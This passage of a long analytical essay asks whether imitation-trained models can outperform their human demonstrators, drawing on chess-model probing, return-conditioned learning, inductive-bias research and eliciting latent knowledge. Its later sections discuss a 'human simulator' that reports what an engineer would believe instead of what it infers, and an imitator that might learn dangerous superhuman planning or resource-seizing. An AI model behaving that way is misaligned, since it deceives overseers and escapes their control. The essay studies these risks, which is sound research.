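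Another participant commented on the same question that they expected at least some limits on the intelligence of a future model trained only to predict text. They were not considering reinforcement learning or other ways of strengthening the model, which suggests that the disagreement was partly about what people would do with an imitator after training it.

Further training could change the chooser. In the route example, it would only have to teach the model to stop lengthening its routes, which might take a few hundred examples. Building a route solver from nothing should take many more. The hypothesis predicts that a little fine-tuning can sometimes cause a large jump in ability. If the model were instead a table of separate people, the same fine-tuning should cause only a small change. A jump would not prove the hypothesis, because a model can also learn a new method quickly when it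 already has most of the components.

Some evidence suggests that base models have abilities that further training can bring out without human answers to copy. Hase, Marks and colleagues developed a method that draws out a base model's skills without human labels. It worked about as well as training on human labels for questions about common misconceptions, checking solutions to maths problems, and judging which replies are helpful. They also used it to train a chat assistant from the base model of Anthropic's Haiku 3.5. That assistant outperformed a similar one trained with human supervision.

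The result fits a competence chooser, since the method may move the model from predicting what some writer would say towards giving its own best judgement. A more ordinary explanation is that human labels contain mistakes, which a method that never uses the labels isn't trained to copy. Beating an assistant trained on human labels is also a lower standard than beating the best people at the task.

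### Could the knowledge stay locked away?

Some commenters on the original post thought that part of the hypothesis had to be true. One pointed out that a large language model has memorised more of Wikipedia and the scientific literature than anyone has. A model trained on public code has learned more programming languages than any programmer, even if a specialist is better at a few of them. The model may imitate one person with limited knowledge in response to any single prompt, but an operator can use many prompts to draw out more knowledge than any individual has.

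The commenter argued that for this pool of knowledge to be out of reach, no prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning could ever let the model use more of it than some human knows. The knowledge would have to be stored as if encrypted, so that it came out only in portions that matched what real people know. The commenter called this a remarkable universal claim with a heavy burden of proof. How far the model could go beyond people would therefore have to be measured, since nobody could deduce it from the training method.

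The post's author replied that a weaker claim was quite plausible. A set of prompts might reach all of the knowledge even if no single prompt could. For example, some facts might be accessible only when the prompt reads as though an American gun-rights activist wrote it, and others only with a different kind of prompt. This would be natural in a model that stores its skills by type of person. The author also pointed out that the original hypothesis predicted access to the pool in sufficiently unfamiliar contexts or after fine-tuning.

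The two positions are compatible. A model could answer questions about water like a hydrologist, as Cunningham expects, and questions about drugs like a pharmacist. If a problem needs both kinds of knowledge, a prompt in the style of either specialist might get only half of the answer. An operator could ask the two questions separately and paste the replies into a third prompt. The operator and the model together would then have solved a problem that neither specialist could solve, although no single prompt had elicited all the knowledge. The model that Abreu and colleagues trained behaved similarly on a small scale. It combined different experts' facts far more reliably when it wrote down the intermediate step first.

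## Evidence that models represent the skill of the person they imitate

If a model contains a competence chooser, it should have a detectable estimate of the imitated person's skill, and changing that estimate should change the quality of its answers. Experiments on chess models have found both. These findings don't show that the models contain a solver stronger than the people they copy, because a model could use the estimate just to choose between a good human answer and a bad one. Evidence for a stronger solver would have to include output better than every demonstrator's, but a model could also produce such output by picking out the best of what the demonstrators did.

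### Reading skill from a chess model

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small language models on 16 million Lichess games. The models learned only to predict the next character of the move list, which didn't include the players' ratings. Estimating the players' skill helps predict their moves, since a beginner and a master often play different moves in the same position.

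To look for such an estimate, Karvonen used a linear probe. As the model reads a game, each layer produces 512 numbers, which make up its internal state at that point. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Karvonen fitted the weights to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. (Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player with a 200-point lead scores about 75%.)

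On the larger, 50-million-parameter model, the probe put players in the right group 90.5% of the time. A probe on a network with random parameters was right 69.3% of the time, so some of the information is easy to extract without learning any chess. When Karvonen also tried predicting exact ratings, the average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for an untrained network, but most of the players were rated between 1550 and 1900, so even a poor guess was seldom far off.

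The skill probe worked best at the last of the model's 16 layers, while probes for piece positions peaked by layer 12. Karvonen hypothesizes that the model works out the board and some possible moves while it estimates the player's skill, and that this estimate then influences which move it selects. This would be a solver followed by a competence chooser. But a probe shows only that information is present, and the model might not use it.

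### Changing the estimate

Karvonen therefore changed the internal state directly. He averaged it over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 games by weak players, and took the difference as a "skill direction" $v$. He then added a multiple of $v$ to the internal state $x$ throughout each game:

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ should raise the model's estimate of the player's skill, and a negative one should lower it. For each setting, the model played 5,000 games against the weakest level of Stockfish, either from the normal starting position or after 20 random moves. The scores count a draw as half a win.

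| Model and start of game | No change | Skill direction added | Skill direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Smaller, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| Larger, after random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| Smaller, after random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Subtracting the direction might have lowered the scores by damaging the model, although the model still made legal moves more than 98% of the time. Damage can't explain why adding the direction helped so much after random moves. Karvonen suggests that 20 random moves look like the play of very weak players, so the model continues as they would. His skill probe supports this, since it classed 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill.

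The larger model could therefore play much better in those positions than it normally did. This is good evidence that an imitator can perform below the ability it has acquired because of its estimate of the player's skill. However, in this unfamiliar situation the model's estimate was low and its play got worse, whereas the hypothesis says that such a situation might lead it to play at full strength.

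From the normal starting position there was little strength to release. A score of $S$ against an opponent corresponds to a rating difference of

$$d = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{S}{1-S}$$

which is 144 points for 69.6% and 167 points for 72.3%. Karvonen puts this level of Stockfish at about 1300, so the larger model improved from roughly 1440 to 1470. The average rating in the training data was 1690. He suggests that the model was already playing about as well as it could, because the typical player in its data was better than it was.

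That comparison is rough, because engine tests and Lichess use different rating scales. But the data also included players above 2050, and nothing suggests that the model came close to them. The small gains may be slightly overstated, since Karvonen reported the best result from several strengths and locations for the change. His experiment shows that a model can estimate skill and that the estimate affects its play, but not that the model can play better than the people it imitates. A model trained only on weak players would test that better. Zhang and colleagues' models beat such players at low temperatures, but changing the temperature doesn't reveal whether a model contains a skill estimate.

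### Chess models that take a rating as input

Other chess models receive the player's rating directly, so they don't have to infer it. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), which introduced the original Maia, found that the natural ways of weakening a chess engine don't make it play like people at a particular level. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced Maia's nine networks with one that takes the position and both players' rating bands as input.

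Maia-2 predicted people's moves correctly 53.3% of the time, averaged over three skill groups, compared with 51.4% for the best of the older networks. Changing only the rating of the player to move changed the model's choice in up to 22% of positions, and changing only the opponent's rating changed it in up to 6%. The probability of the correct move rose steadily with the stated rating in 27% of positions, compared with about 1% for the nine separate networks.

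Maia-2's designers built it with one part that resembles a solver and another that resembles a chooser. The first analyses the position without any information about the players, and the second combines that analysis with their ratings. Tang and colleagues used probes before and after the second part to measure how closely the model's internal state matched Stockfish's evaluation of the position. After the second part, the match was closer for higher stated ratings, but less close than before the ratings were added. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model may be adjusting for human imperfections. The match for simpler facts, such as whether a player has both bishops, did not depend on the stated ratings.

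This may happen because the later layers only have to predict a move, so they don't keep a full evaluation in a form that a simple probe can read. That is a more ordinary explanation than a chooser discarding part of a solver's work, which is what the result looks like. The result also doesn't show that the earlier analysis was better than a strong player's. To predict both beginners and masters, the model needs to understand chess better than beginners do, but not better than masters do.

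*Playing Dumb* (2026) studies how a single chess network, Maia-2, simulates players of different skill. The paper holds the position and the network's parameters fixed and changes only the stated rating, which is the same for both players. The same output layer converts the final internal state into a move at every rating, so any difference in skill must already exist in that state.

*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) describes a network that was already a strong chess player before it was trained to imitate people. It began as a pre-trained version of Leela, an open-source engine modelled on the self-taught program AlphaZero. The researchers then trained it on 256 million positions from human games, with ratings from 400 to 2800 as part of the input. If this network ever outplayed the people in its data, the strength could have come from Leela, so we can't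 use it to learn whether imitation alone would produce a strong player.

### Requesting a rating above the data

Maia-2 puts all players rated above 2000 into one band, so an operator can't request a player stronger than that group. Some other models use a continuous scale, which *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduced with a model called Allie. If each rating were a separate symbol, there would be few games for each one, and nothing built into the model would indicate that 1500 is closer to 1505 than to 2000.

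*Chessformer* (2026) uses the same approach for Maia-3. The model learns one vector for a rating of 0 and another for a rating of 5000, and it represents a rating of $k$ as a mixture of the two:

$$e_k = \Big(1-\frac{k}{5000}\Big)e_{\text{weak}} + \frac{k}{5000}\,e_{\text{strong}}$$

Human ratings run from about 500 to 3000, so the strong vector's share for human players is between 10% and 60%. An operator could enter 4000, for a share of 80%, which no human player's rating would produce. *Chessformer* calls the strong vector "engine-level", but that name doesn't mean the model can play like an engine. If the model has learned only from people, its play at 4000 is extrapolation.

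Suppose that, in some position, 50% of players rated 1500 find the best move, as do 60% of those rated 2000 and about 69% of those rated 2500. The odds of finding it grow by half with every 500 points. A model that continued this pattern would find the move 88% of the time when asked to play at 4000, while one that levelled off at 3000 would find it 77% of the time. If players of every rating find the best move equally rarely in another position, continuing the pattern gives no improvement there. Requesting a very high rating could therefore strengthen habits that distinguish good players from bad ones, perhaps enough to beat every human, but the model would need some other source for moves that strong players miss as often as weak ones.

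Some of the improvement could also come from more consistent play. *UniMaia* (2026), which takes the rating as part of a written description of the player, generally predicts strong players' moves more accurately than weak players' because strong players' moves vary less. Requesting a high rating may therefore remove scattered mistakes, much as sampling at a low temperature does.

### Playing a child or an expert

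A prompt can also set a language model's level of skill by assigning it a role. In *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) used prompts containing the phrase "If you were a", followed by a role such as a four-year-old or an ornithologist. They tested Vicuna-13B, an open model, and the version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5. Developers had fine-tuned both to follow instructions, so neither was a base model. Both are several generations old by 2026, so the size of the effects may be different in current models.

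In one test, Vicuna chose ten times between two options with different average payouts and saw its earnings after each choice. Salewski and colleagues ran 2,000 of these games for each assigned age and each of six prompt wordings. As the assigned age rose from 2 to 20, the model earned more and explored the less familiar option less. Between 20 and 60, age had no significant effect on its earnings. Psychologists have found similar patterns in people.

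Another test used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. On average, Vicuna was most accurate when its role was an expert in the exact subject, less accurate as an expert in a related subject, and less accurate still as an expert in an unrelated one. The pattern was less clear where the model scored close to chance. Apparently, a role can only bring out knowledge that the model already has.

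The largest reported difference came from a test in which the models described 196 types of car in about 45 words each, without naming them. An image-recognition system then used the descriptions to identify photographs of the cars. It was right about 4% of the time when ChatGPT wrote as a two-year-old, and 54.9% of the time when ChatGPT wrote as a 20-year-old. Much of that gap may come from vocabulary, since a toddler's description would leave out most of what distinguishes one car from another. Vocabulary can't explain the MMLU results, because each answer was a single letter.

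The roles also affected performance in ways unrelated to expertise. ChatGPT described both birds and cars better in the role of a white person than in that of a black person, while Vicuna described cars better in the role of a black person. A model that learns from text how competently to answer in each role might therefore reflect stereotypes rather than people's actual ability.

Salewski and colleagues compared roles with each other, not with real children or experts, so their results show that a stated role can control performance, but not that a model playing an expert outperforms a real one. On world religions, one of the subjects where the expert role helped most, Vicuna scored a little over 60%.

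### Requesting a higher score than the data contain

In tasks with a numerical score, return-conditioned imitation lets researchers request a higher score than any in the training data. They label each recorded episode with its return, the total reward it earned, and train a model to predict the recorded actions from the situation and the label. After training, they enter the return they want. This is still imitation, even though rewards appear in the input, because the training loss measures only how well the model predicts the recorded actions.

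Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, did this with the same kind of network that language models use. At each step $t$ the label is the reward still to come, up to the final step $T$:

$$\hat R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$$

If the operator asks for 100 points and the first action earns 10, the next step's target is 90. On every task that Chen and colleagues checked, the requested and actual returns were highly correlated, so the requested return controls the output.

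Chen and colleagues got their most striking result in a game where a player must pick up a key in one room, cross a second room and reach a door in a third. The demonstrator acted at random and succeeded only 3.1% of the time. After training on 10,000 of its episodes, an ordinary imitator succeeded 1.6% of the time and the Decision Transformer 94.6%. This counts as transcendence, but roughly 300 of the training episodes would have shown a success, and the return label let the model pick those out. An imitator trained only on the successful episodes did about as well, at 95.1%.

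Tests on simulated robots also suggest that most of the benefit comes from selection. Some of the data came from a program that scored about a third as well as an expert. Chen and colleagues requested expert-level returns for two robots, a hopper and a walker. In the table, an expert scores 100.

| Robot and data | Decision Transformer | Ordinary imitator |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mediocre program | 67.6 | 63.9 |
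| Walker, mediocre program | 74.0 | 77.3 |
| Hopper, recordings from a program still learning | 82.7 | 27.6 |
| Walker, recordings from a program still learning | 66.6 | 36.9 |

Asking for expert performance made little difference when the recordings came from one mediocre program. It helped much more when the recordings came from different stages of a program's training, because the label could then separate good episodes from bad ones. Across eight robot datasets, the Decision Transformer averaged 56.1, and an imitator trained only on the best 10% of the data averaged 56.7.

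In two Atari games, Chen and colleagues set the Decision Transformer's target return to about five times the highest return in its training data. On a scale where a professional player scores 100, it scored 2.5 on Seaquest and 15.4 on Qbert, while an ordinary imitator scored 2.1 and 17.3. Chen and colleagues cite Seaquest as evidence that the model can sometimes extrapolate beyond the best return in its data. Even if it did, its Seaquest score was still a small fraction of a professional's.

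### When a higher request fails

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what such a model learns from unlimited data. Let $\beta(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the demonstrators take action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $g$ be the requested return. The model's probability of taking that action is

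$$\pi(a \mid s,g)=\beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s,a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

This is the calculation behind Shlomi's suggestion to tell a chess model that White wins. It raises the probability of actions that tended to come before the requested result, but it doesn't search for the best action. If no episode earned $g$, the fraction is zero divided by zero, and the data don't determine what the model does.

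Brandfonbrener and colleagues also proved a limit on how far the model's expected return $J$ can fall short of the request. Suppose an episode has $H$ steps worth up to one point each, a share of at least $\alpha$ of the recorded episodes earned exactly $g$, and the environment departs from its predictable behaviour with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step. If the target also falls by each reward received, as it does in the Decision Transformer, then

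$$g-J \le \varepsilon\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\Big)H^2$$

In a fully predictable environment, $\varepsilon$ is zero, so the model achieves any return that occurs in the data. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $H = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the shortfall is at most 1.2 points out of 10. If only one episode in a thousand earned the requested return ($\alpha = 0.001$), the limit rises to about 100 points, which is uninformative because only 10 points are available. For a return above everything in the data, $\alpha$ is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

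Luck causes one kind of failure. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.9, while another gives 1 with a probability of 10% and otherwise nothing. Only the second action ever gives 1, so a model asked for a reward of 1 always chooses it and gets 0.1 on average. Similarly, a model asked to match the best investment returns on record might copy people who took a reckless bet and won.

Return-conditioned models can also fail when luck plays no part. Suppose that recorded trips from town A go to either B or D and then reach a dead end, while trips from town C go through B to the destination. A traveller could reach the destination from A by going through B. Finding that route requires combining parts of different episodes, which is called trajectory stitching. But no recorded trip from A succeeded, so asking for success gives the model no reason to prefer the road to B over the road to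 D. Brandfonbrener and colleagues showed that return-conditioned models can't do trajectory stitching in general. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls this inability the central limitation of the Decision Transformer and covers later variants designed to address it.

Chen and colleagues had seen some stitching in a simpler task. They trained a model on 1,000 random walks through a network of 20 points and had it look for short routes. Of the routes it produced, 15.8% were new combinations of pieces from different walks. Unlike in the other experiments, the model predicted its own target return, with an added bias toward short routes.

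Good episodes can also be too rare to learn from. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed a predictable task of $H$ steps in which the number of recordings needed grows in proportion to $10^{H/2}$, or about ten billion for 20 steps. They also tested a simulated object that had to cross a penalty ring to reach a goal. The recordings showed random movement, and most paths that reached the goal would have lost more points in the ring than they gained. Return-conditioned models trained on these recordings never learned to earn a positive total, though they did well when the reward increased gradually towards the goal.

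Brandfonbrener and colleagues concluded that the best episodes in the data fundamentally limit this method, but noted that a model with suitable structure can use low-return episodes to learn about high returns. Suppose a robot's recordings show it throwing a ball with 1 to 5 units of force, and the ball always travels two metres per unit. A model that has learned this relationship would use a force of 7 when asked for 14 metres. If the robot can throw that hard, the ball would go farther than in any recording. Another model could fit the same recordings equally well but never use a force above 5.

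## How inductive bias chooses between rules that fit the same answers

Human answers, like the recordings of the ball-throwing robot, fit more than one rule. An imitator could learn to answer correctly or to answer as a person would. These rules agree wherever people are right, so no number of correct human answers can favour one rule over the other.

Even a million correct three-digit sums would not determine whether the model adds two 30-digit numbers correctly or makes the mistakes a person would. Human mistakes in the training data would distinguish these two rules, but only on the kinds of question where people made them.

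Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied this problem with functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return yes or no, so there are only 128 possible questions. A network that has learned the answers to 64 of them could still answer the other 64 in $2^{64}$ ways, or about $2\times10^{19}$. A learner that chose among these at random would get half of the answers right on average. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, every learner does equally badly on new questions when we average over all the functions it might have to learn. A learner can only do well if its inductive bias suits the functions that actually occur.

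### The preference for simple functions

To measure a network's bias before any training, Mingard and colleagues gave it random parameters 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. The share of settings that produce a function $f$ is its prior probability, $P(f)$. They measured the function's complexity, $K(f)$, by how well its list of 128 answers compresses. A list that says yes throughout has very low complexity, and one that looks like coin tosses has high complexity. For a typical network, the relationship was roughly

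$$P(f)\propto 2^{-K(f)}$$

Each extra bit of complexity halves the probability that the network starts with a particular function, but it also doubles the number of functions. The two effects cancel, so the network is about equally likely to start with a simple function as with a complex one. This balance is sensitive to how fast the probability falls. If the probability fell only as $2^{-0.8K}$, where $K$ is the complexity in bits, the network would be $2^{0.2\times 50}$, or about a thousand, times as likely to start at complexity 100 as at complexity 50.

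Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by drawing the initial parameters from a wider range. The altered networks still learned all 64 training answers, but when the target function was simple, they made many more mistakes on the other 64 than the original networks did. When the target function was very complex, both did badly. The researchers also predicted how complex a trained network's function would be by combining the prior with the training data, and their predictions closely matched the results of 1,000 training runs. Networks trained to recognise handwritten digits and small photographs showed a similar pattern.

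This is good evidence that networks prefer simple functions, but the test questions always came from the same pool as the training questions. The result therefore helps explain why a network trained on three-digit sums can add two new three-digit numbers, but is much less useful for predicting what it does with 30-digit ones. Mingard and colleagues expect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the training procedure adds to the initial preference for simplicity.

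### Architecture and computation

Some of the bias comes from the architecture, the way a network's parts fit together. *Neural Redshift* (2024) finds that networks with random, untrained parameters already tend to compute simple functions. One cause is the activation function, which each unit applies to its input before passing the result on. The most common one, ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged.

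In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether ReLU's bias suits every task. They repeatedly trained networks while automatically adjusting the activation function to improve performance on held-out data. For image classification, the best functions they found were hardly better than ReLU, and some closely resembled a widely used smooth variant. But new activation functions clearly helped when networks had to predict an image's class as a number, a harder version of the same task. They also helped on 16 tabular datasets, a kind of data on which ordinary networks often do worse than decision trees. In these cases the better networks had learned more complex functions. In tabular data, the correct answer may change abruptly between Friday and Saturday, and ReLU networks tend to smooth over such jumps.

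The architecture also fixes how many steps a language model performs per token, so the model can't learn a rule that needs more steps, even if the rule is short. A program that plays perfect chess by trying every continuation would fit on a page, but no network could run it in a single pass. On hard questions, this limit can exclude the correct rule and leave only shortcuts, including the ones people use. Letting the model write out intermediate steps relaxes the limit.

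### What gradient descent adds

Researchers disagree about how much of the bias comes from gradient descent. According to the volume hypothesis, most parameter settings that fit the training data also do well on new examples, so any reasonable way of finding one would work. The simplest test of this is guess and check, which draws settings at random until one fits the training data.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that making networks wider improved the results of gradient descent but hardly affected those of random sampling. Gradient descent therefore seemed to have a useful bias of its own. Making networks deeper worsened the results of both methods, which suggests that the architecture was responsible. However, random sampling becomes impossibly slow as the data grow, and these experiments used no more than 32 training examples.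 A different method, applied to much larger data sets, had mostly supported the volume hypothesis.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied sizes in between. Their algorithm moves through parameter settings and increasingly avoids combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited. This let them estimate how many settings give each combination, including very rare ones. The table gives test accuracy for their basic network on handwritten digits, where guessing would score 10%.

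| Training images | Typical random setting that fits | Gradient descent | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The advantage of gradient descent generally shrank as the data grew, but did not disappear. In a deeper network, the advantage rose from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images. These networks had at most about 152,000 parameters, each restricted to two values, so the results don't show how much gradient descent contributes in a language model.

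Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved that a network's shape can determine whether it needs gradient descent to generalize (*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*). Their simplified networks multiply matrices together to reconstruct a hidden matrix from a few measurements. The alternative to gradient descent was guess and check, which draws random settings until one fits the data. As the network gets wider, guess and check becomes no better than drawing one random setting and ignoring the data. As it gets deeper, under somewhat different conditions, guess and check becomes perfect. Gradient descent did well in both cases.

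This result is closer to extrapolation than the image experiments are, because Alexander and colleagues scored the networks only on measurements that the training data left completely undetermined. Their scores therefore depended entirely on their inductive bias. But the hidden matrix was simple in a specific mathematical sense, and the correct answers to hard human questions may not be simple in the same way.

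Earlier research that Pakman and colleagues cite also found that networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn simple patterns before they memorise noise. An imitator might therefore learn a general method early in training and people's particular mistakes later, so stopping early could leave it closer to the correct rule. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) contrasts explanations based on how common good parameter settings are with explanations based on how learning unfolds. If the order of learning matters, two models with the same architecture and data could extrapolate differently because their training ended at different times.

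### When the simple rule is the wrong one

A preference for simplicity doesn't always favour the correct rule. If every husky in a set of photographs stands on snow, "white pixels at the bottom" may be simpler for a network than any description of the dog. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that trivial solutions probably don't exist for problems that have puzzled engineers for decades, so a simple rule that seems to solve one is likely to rely on a shortcut that will fail under new conditions. The paper suggests checking for shortcuts by training a deliberately small network. If that network can solve the problem, the data probably contain a shortcut.

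How simple a rule is also depends on the language used to describe it. A person can describe a wolf-like dog in a short phrase, while a network that starts from pixels has to build the concept from edges and textures. Whether the correct rule or the human one is simpler varies by subject. In arithmetic the correct rule is simpler, because a rule that reproduces people's answers needs the compact correct method plus a description of their mistakes. Where no compact theory exists, as perhaps in predicting which start-up will succeed, people's rules of thumb may be far shorter than any rule that gets the answers right.

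### Counting the cost of human errors

For a subject like arithmetic, we can compare the rules by counting bits. A rule's description length is the number of bits needed to write down the rule plus the number needed to record the answers using it. The best explanation is the rule with the lowest total.

Suppose that people answer yes-or-no questions and get 5% of them wrong. The correct rule doesn't predict which answers will be wrong, so each record costs

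$$-0.05\log_2 0.05-0.95\log_2 0.95\approx 0.286 \text{ bits}$$

Now suppose the errors follow a pattern that takes 2,000 bits to describe on top of the correct rule. The human rule includes this pattern and predicts every answer, so it needs the 2,000 extra bits once and no more bits for each answer. It becomes the shorter explanation after about 7,000 answers (2,000/0.286).

| Number of answers | Extra bits for the correct rule | Extra bits for the human rule |
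|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 286 | 2,000 |
| 7,000 | 2,005 | 2,000 |
| 100,000 | 28,640 | 2,000 |

If a rule's prior probability halves with every added bit of complexity, as in the networks that Mingard and colleagues studied, the switch is abrupt. Only 100 answers past the crossing point, the human rule has a 28.6-bit advantage, making it about 400 million times as probable as the other rule.

With a small data set, the best explanation is that people answer correctly apart from some noise. A model that learned this would make random errors at temperature 1 and almost none at a low temperature, so it could easily outperform the people it imitates. With a large data set, the best explanation includes the mistakes people consistently make. Lowering the temperature no longer helps, because the model assigns high probability to those wrong answers. More data of the same kind can therefore make an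 imitator's answers less accurate, even as it gets better at predicting what people would say.

With an intermediate number of answers, a cruder rule may give the shortest total description. Suppose 200 bits are enough to describe a class of tricky questions, which make up a tenth of the total. People get 32% of these wrong and 2% of the others, which is still 5% overall. Identifying the tricky questions reduces the description length of the answers to about 0.218 bits each. The total description is shorter with the crude rule than with the correct one after about 2,900 answers, and the full human rule makes it shorter still only after about 8,300. A learner that chose the shortest description would first treat all errors as noise, then learn which questions are tricky, and finally learn the actual mistakes.

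If each subject has its own pattern of errors, the totals apply to each subject separately. In a million records, a subject that makes up one in a thousand has only 1,000 answers, and its errors take 286 bits to record. Learning a 2,000-bit pattern would take more bits than it could save. An imitator could therefore reproduce people's mistakes on common subjects but answer correctly on rare ones, if the general method works for both. Errors with no pattern remain noise no matter how much data there is.

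Description length is only a rough model of training, because gradient descent doesn't compare finished rules and ordinary training doesn't explicitly penalise a rule for its length. Description length also ignores how long a rule takes to run. Abreu and colleagues made a similar assumption about memorised tables, but it was a poor predictor of how well their model combined facts.

The 2,000-bit figure also depends on what the model has already learned. A base model has been trained on a huge amount of human writing and may already represent common misconceptions. If picking out the relevant ones takes only 100 bits, inductive bias favors the human rule after about 350 answers. The number of records alone is therefore not enough to work out the crossing point, and the same uncertainty applies to a strong model that learns from a weaker one's labels.

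### Human simulators and direct translators

The same choice between rules arises in research on eliciting latent knowledge, which aims to get a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. One rule, the direct translator, puts the model's understanding of the situation into words. The other, the human simulator, predicts what a person would say and gives that answer, even if the model could give a better one.

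Suppose a model monitors a chemical plant and learns to answer the question "Is the valve shut?" from cases where engineers had inspected the valve. Both rules fit those answers. Later a gauge jams and shows that the valve is shut, but the model can infer from temperatures elsewhere that it is open. The direct translator reports that it is open, and the human simulator reports that it is shut, because an engineer reading the gauge would think so. (The direct translator isn't always right, since the model's understanding can be mistaken too.)

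Careful labelling helps because, if every training label is correct, the direct translator needs no extra bits to encode errors, and more data no longer favours the simulator. But even a few systematic mistakes matter in a large data set. With an error rate of 0.1%, encoding the errors without learning their pattern takes about 0.011 bits per answer, so learning a 2,000-bit pattern that predicts them saves bits overall after about 175,000 answers.

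Even when every label is correct, a direct translator and a human simulator fit the labels equally well. Which one the model learns then depends on how complex each rule is and how much computation it takes. A direct translator has to map the model's internal concepts onto human words, which may be difficult if the model represents the plant with concepts that no engineer uses. A human simulator needs a model of what engineers believe, and a model trained on human text may already have one, so the simulator could be simpler to add. But simulating a person means working out what that person would notice and conclude, which could take more computation than reading off an answer the model already has. Reasoning alone can't settle which rule training favors, and the outcome may vary from one kind of question to another.

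### Imitative generalisation

One proposed remedy is to use human judgement, instead of the network's inductive bias, to choose between the rules. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* explains a simplified version of Christiano's method for doing this. In its example, the labelled photographs show huskies only on snow, some of the unlabelled ones show them on grass, and the human labellers don't know the breed.

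The method searches for a set of written instructions, $z$, for labelling the photographs. If $x_i$ is a photograph and $y_i$ its label, the best instructions are those that maximise

$$\log P_H(z)+\sum_i \log P_H(y_i\mid x_i,z)$$

The first term is how plausible people find the instructions before seeing any labels. The second is how probable people following the instructions would consider the recorded labels. Since nobody could judge enough candidate instructions by hand, models learn to imitate both judgements. People then use the highest-scoring instructions to label some of the new photographs, and a final model learns from those labels.

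"A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is a picture with a white lower half" predict the training labels equally well. If people find the first description a thousand times as plausible, it scores a thousand times higher overall, and people using it can recognise a husky on grass. At every stage the models imitate people only on material like their training examples, so the method doesn't rely on how a network extrapolates. It aims to produce the answer a person would give after learning from all the data, which could go well beyond what any actual person knows.

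That depends on finding instructions that people can use. Long instructions are difficult to search for because there is no gradient to follow, and they might be too long for anyone to read. Some knowledge may not fit into words. A blind person labelling photographs from written instructions would have to calculate edges and shapes pixel by pixel, and people might find instructions about how proteins fold just as hard to follow.

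The post therefore considers replacing the text with a neural network that has notes on what its parts do. One unit might be labelled "dog ears" and another "husky". But a snow detector labelled "husky" would fit the training photographs just as well. People would have to notice that this unit responds to snow without any contribution from ears or fur, and this gets harder as the network grows. The models might also imitate human judgements of plausibility inaccurately. The post describes the scheme as more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

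The method also depends on people judging plausibility well. If astronomers had thought circular orbits a million times as plausible as ellipses, Brahe's records could still have overcome that preference, because circles and ellipses predict different positions for Mars. But when two sets of instructions fit all the data equally well, the data can't correct a mistaken preference. Imitative generalisation is a promising way to choose between rules that people can understand and compare, but so far it helps little with knowledge that people can't understand or compare.

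### Is perfect planning simpler than human planning?

Krueger's argument in his 2019 post, *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, also rests on a preference for simplicity. He worries that an imitator could learn superhuman planning because it is simpler than human planning. For example, a person may look only a limited number of steps ahead, while the imitator infers the same planning process without the limit. He also argues that the imitator's copy of human planning won't be exact, so it might plan towards goals that people don't have.

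Cohen and Hutter object that a learner has to explain its whole data set. A model in which people act like people in most situations but plan optimally in a few special ones is more complicated than one in which they always act like people. No one could assemble a data set of only optimal decisions, because people can't generally recognise them. If optimal planning means seizing all available resources to ensure success, no human has ever done it, so all the records contradict a model that predicts it.

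They also consider whether a learner might settle on the wrong explanation because it closely resembles the right one. They answer that an advanced learner would probably find the small change that improves its predictions.

Counting bits favors a planner with human limits when those limits affect choices in the training data. Suppose it takes 20 bits to add "but look only three steps ahead" to a description of a planner. If the unlimited planner gives a person's actual choice a probability of 1% whenever the limit matters, each such record adds 6.6 bits to its total. Four records are enough to make the limited planner the better explanation. But if the limit never affects a decision in the data, the unlimited planner remains the shorter explanation, and the model has to extrapolate in situations where the limit would matter.

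Krueger called Cohen's version of this reply a very good argument, but he pictured neural networks learning in a less orderly way. A network might suddenly acquire planning as a general explanation and only later add human limits and shortcuts, and until then it could be a dangerous planner. This is possible in principle, and the tendency to learn simple patterns first gives it some support. But the network would also have to plan better than people at that stage, and none of the experiments on simplicity shows this.

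His premise about simplicity is the weaker part. Perfect planning has a short description because it can leave out how long the search takes. One commenter on his post suggested that the shortest program for reproducing a terabyte of human decisions might simulate the whole universe and point to the hard drive that stores them. No network could run that program or search exhaustively for the best plan, so it needs a fast approximation, which may take much longer to describe.

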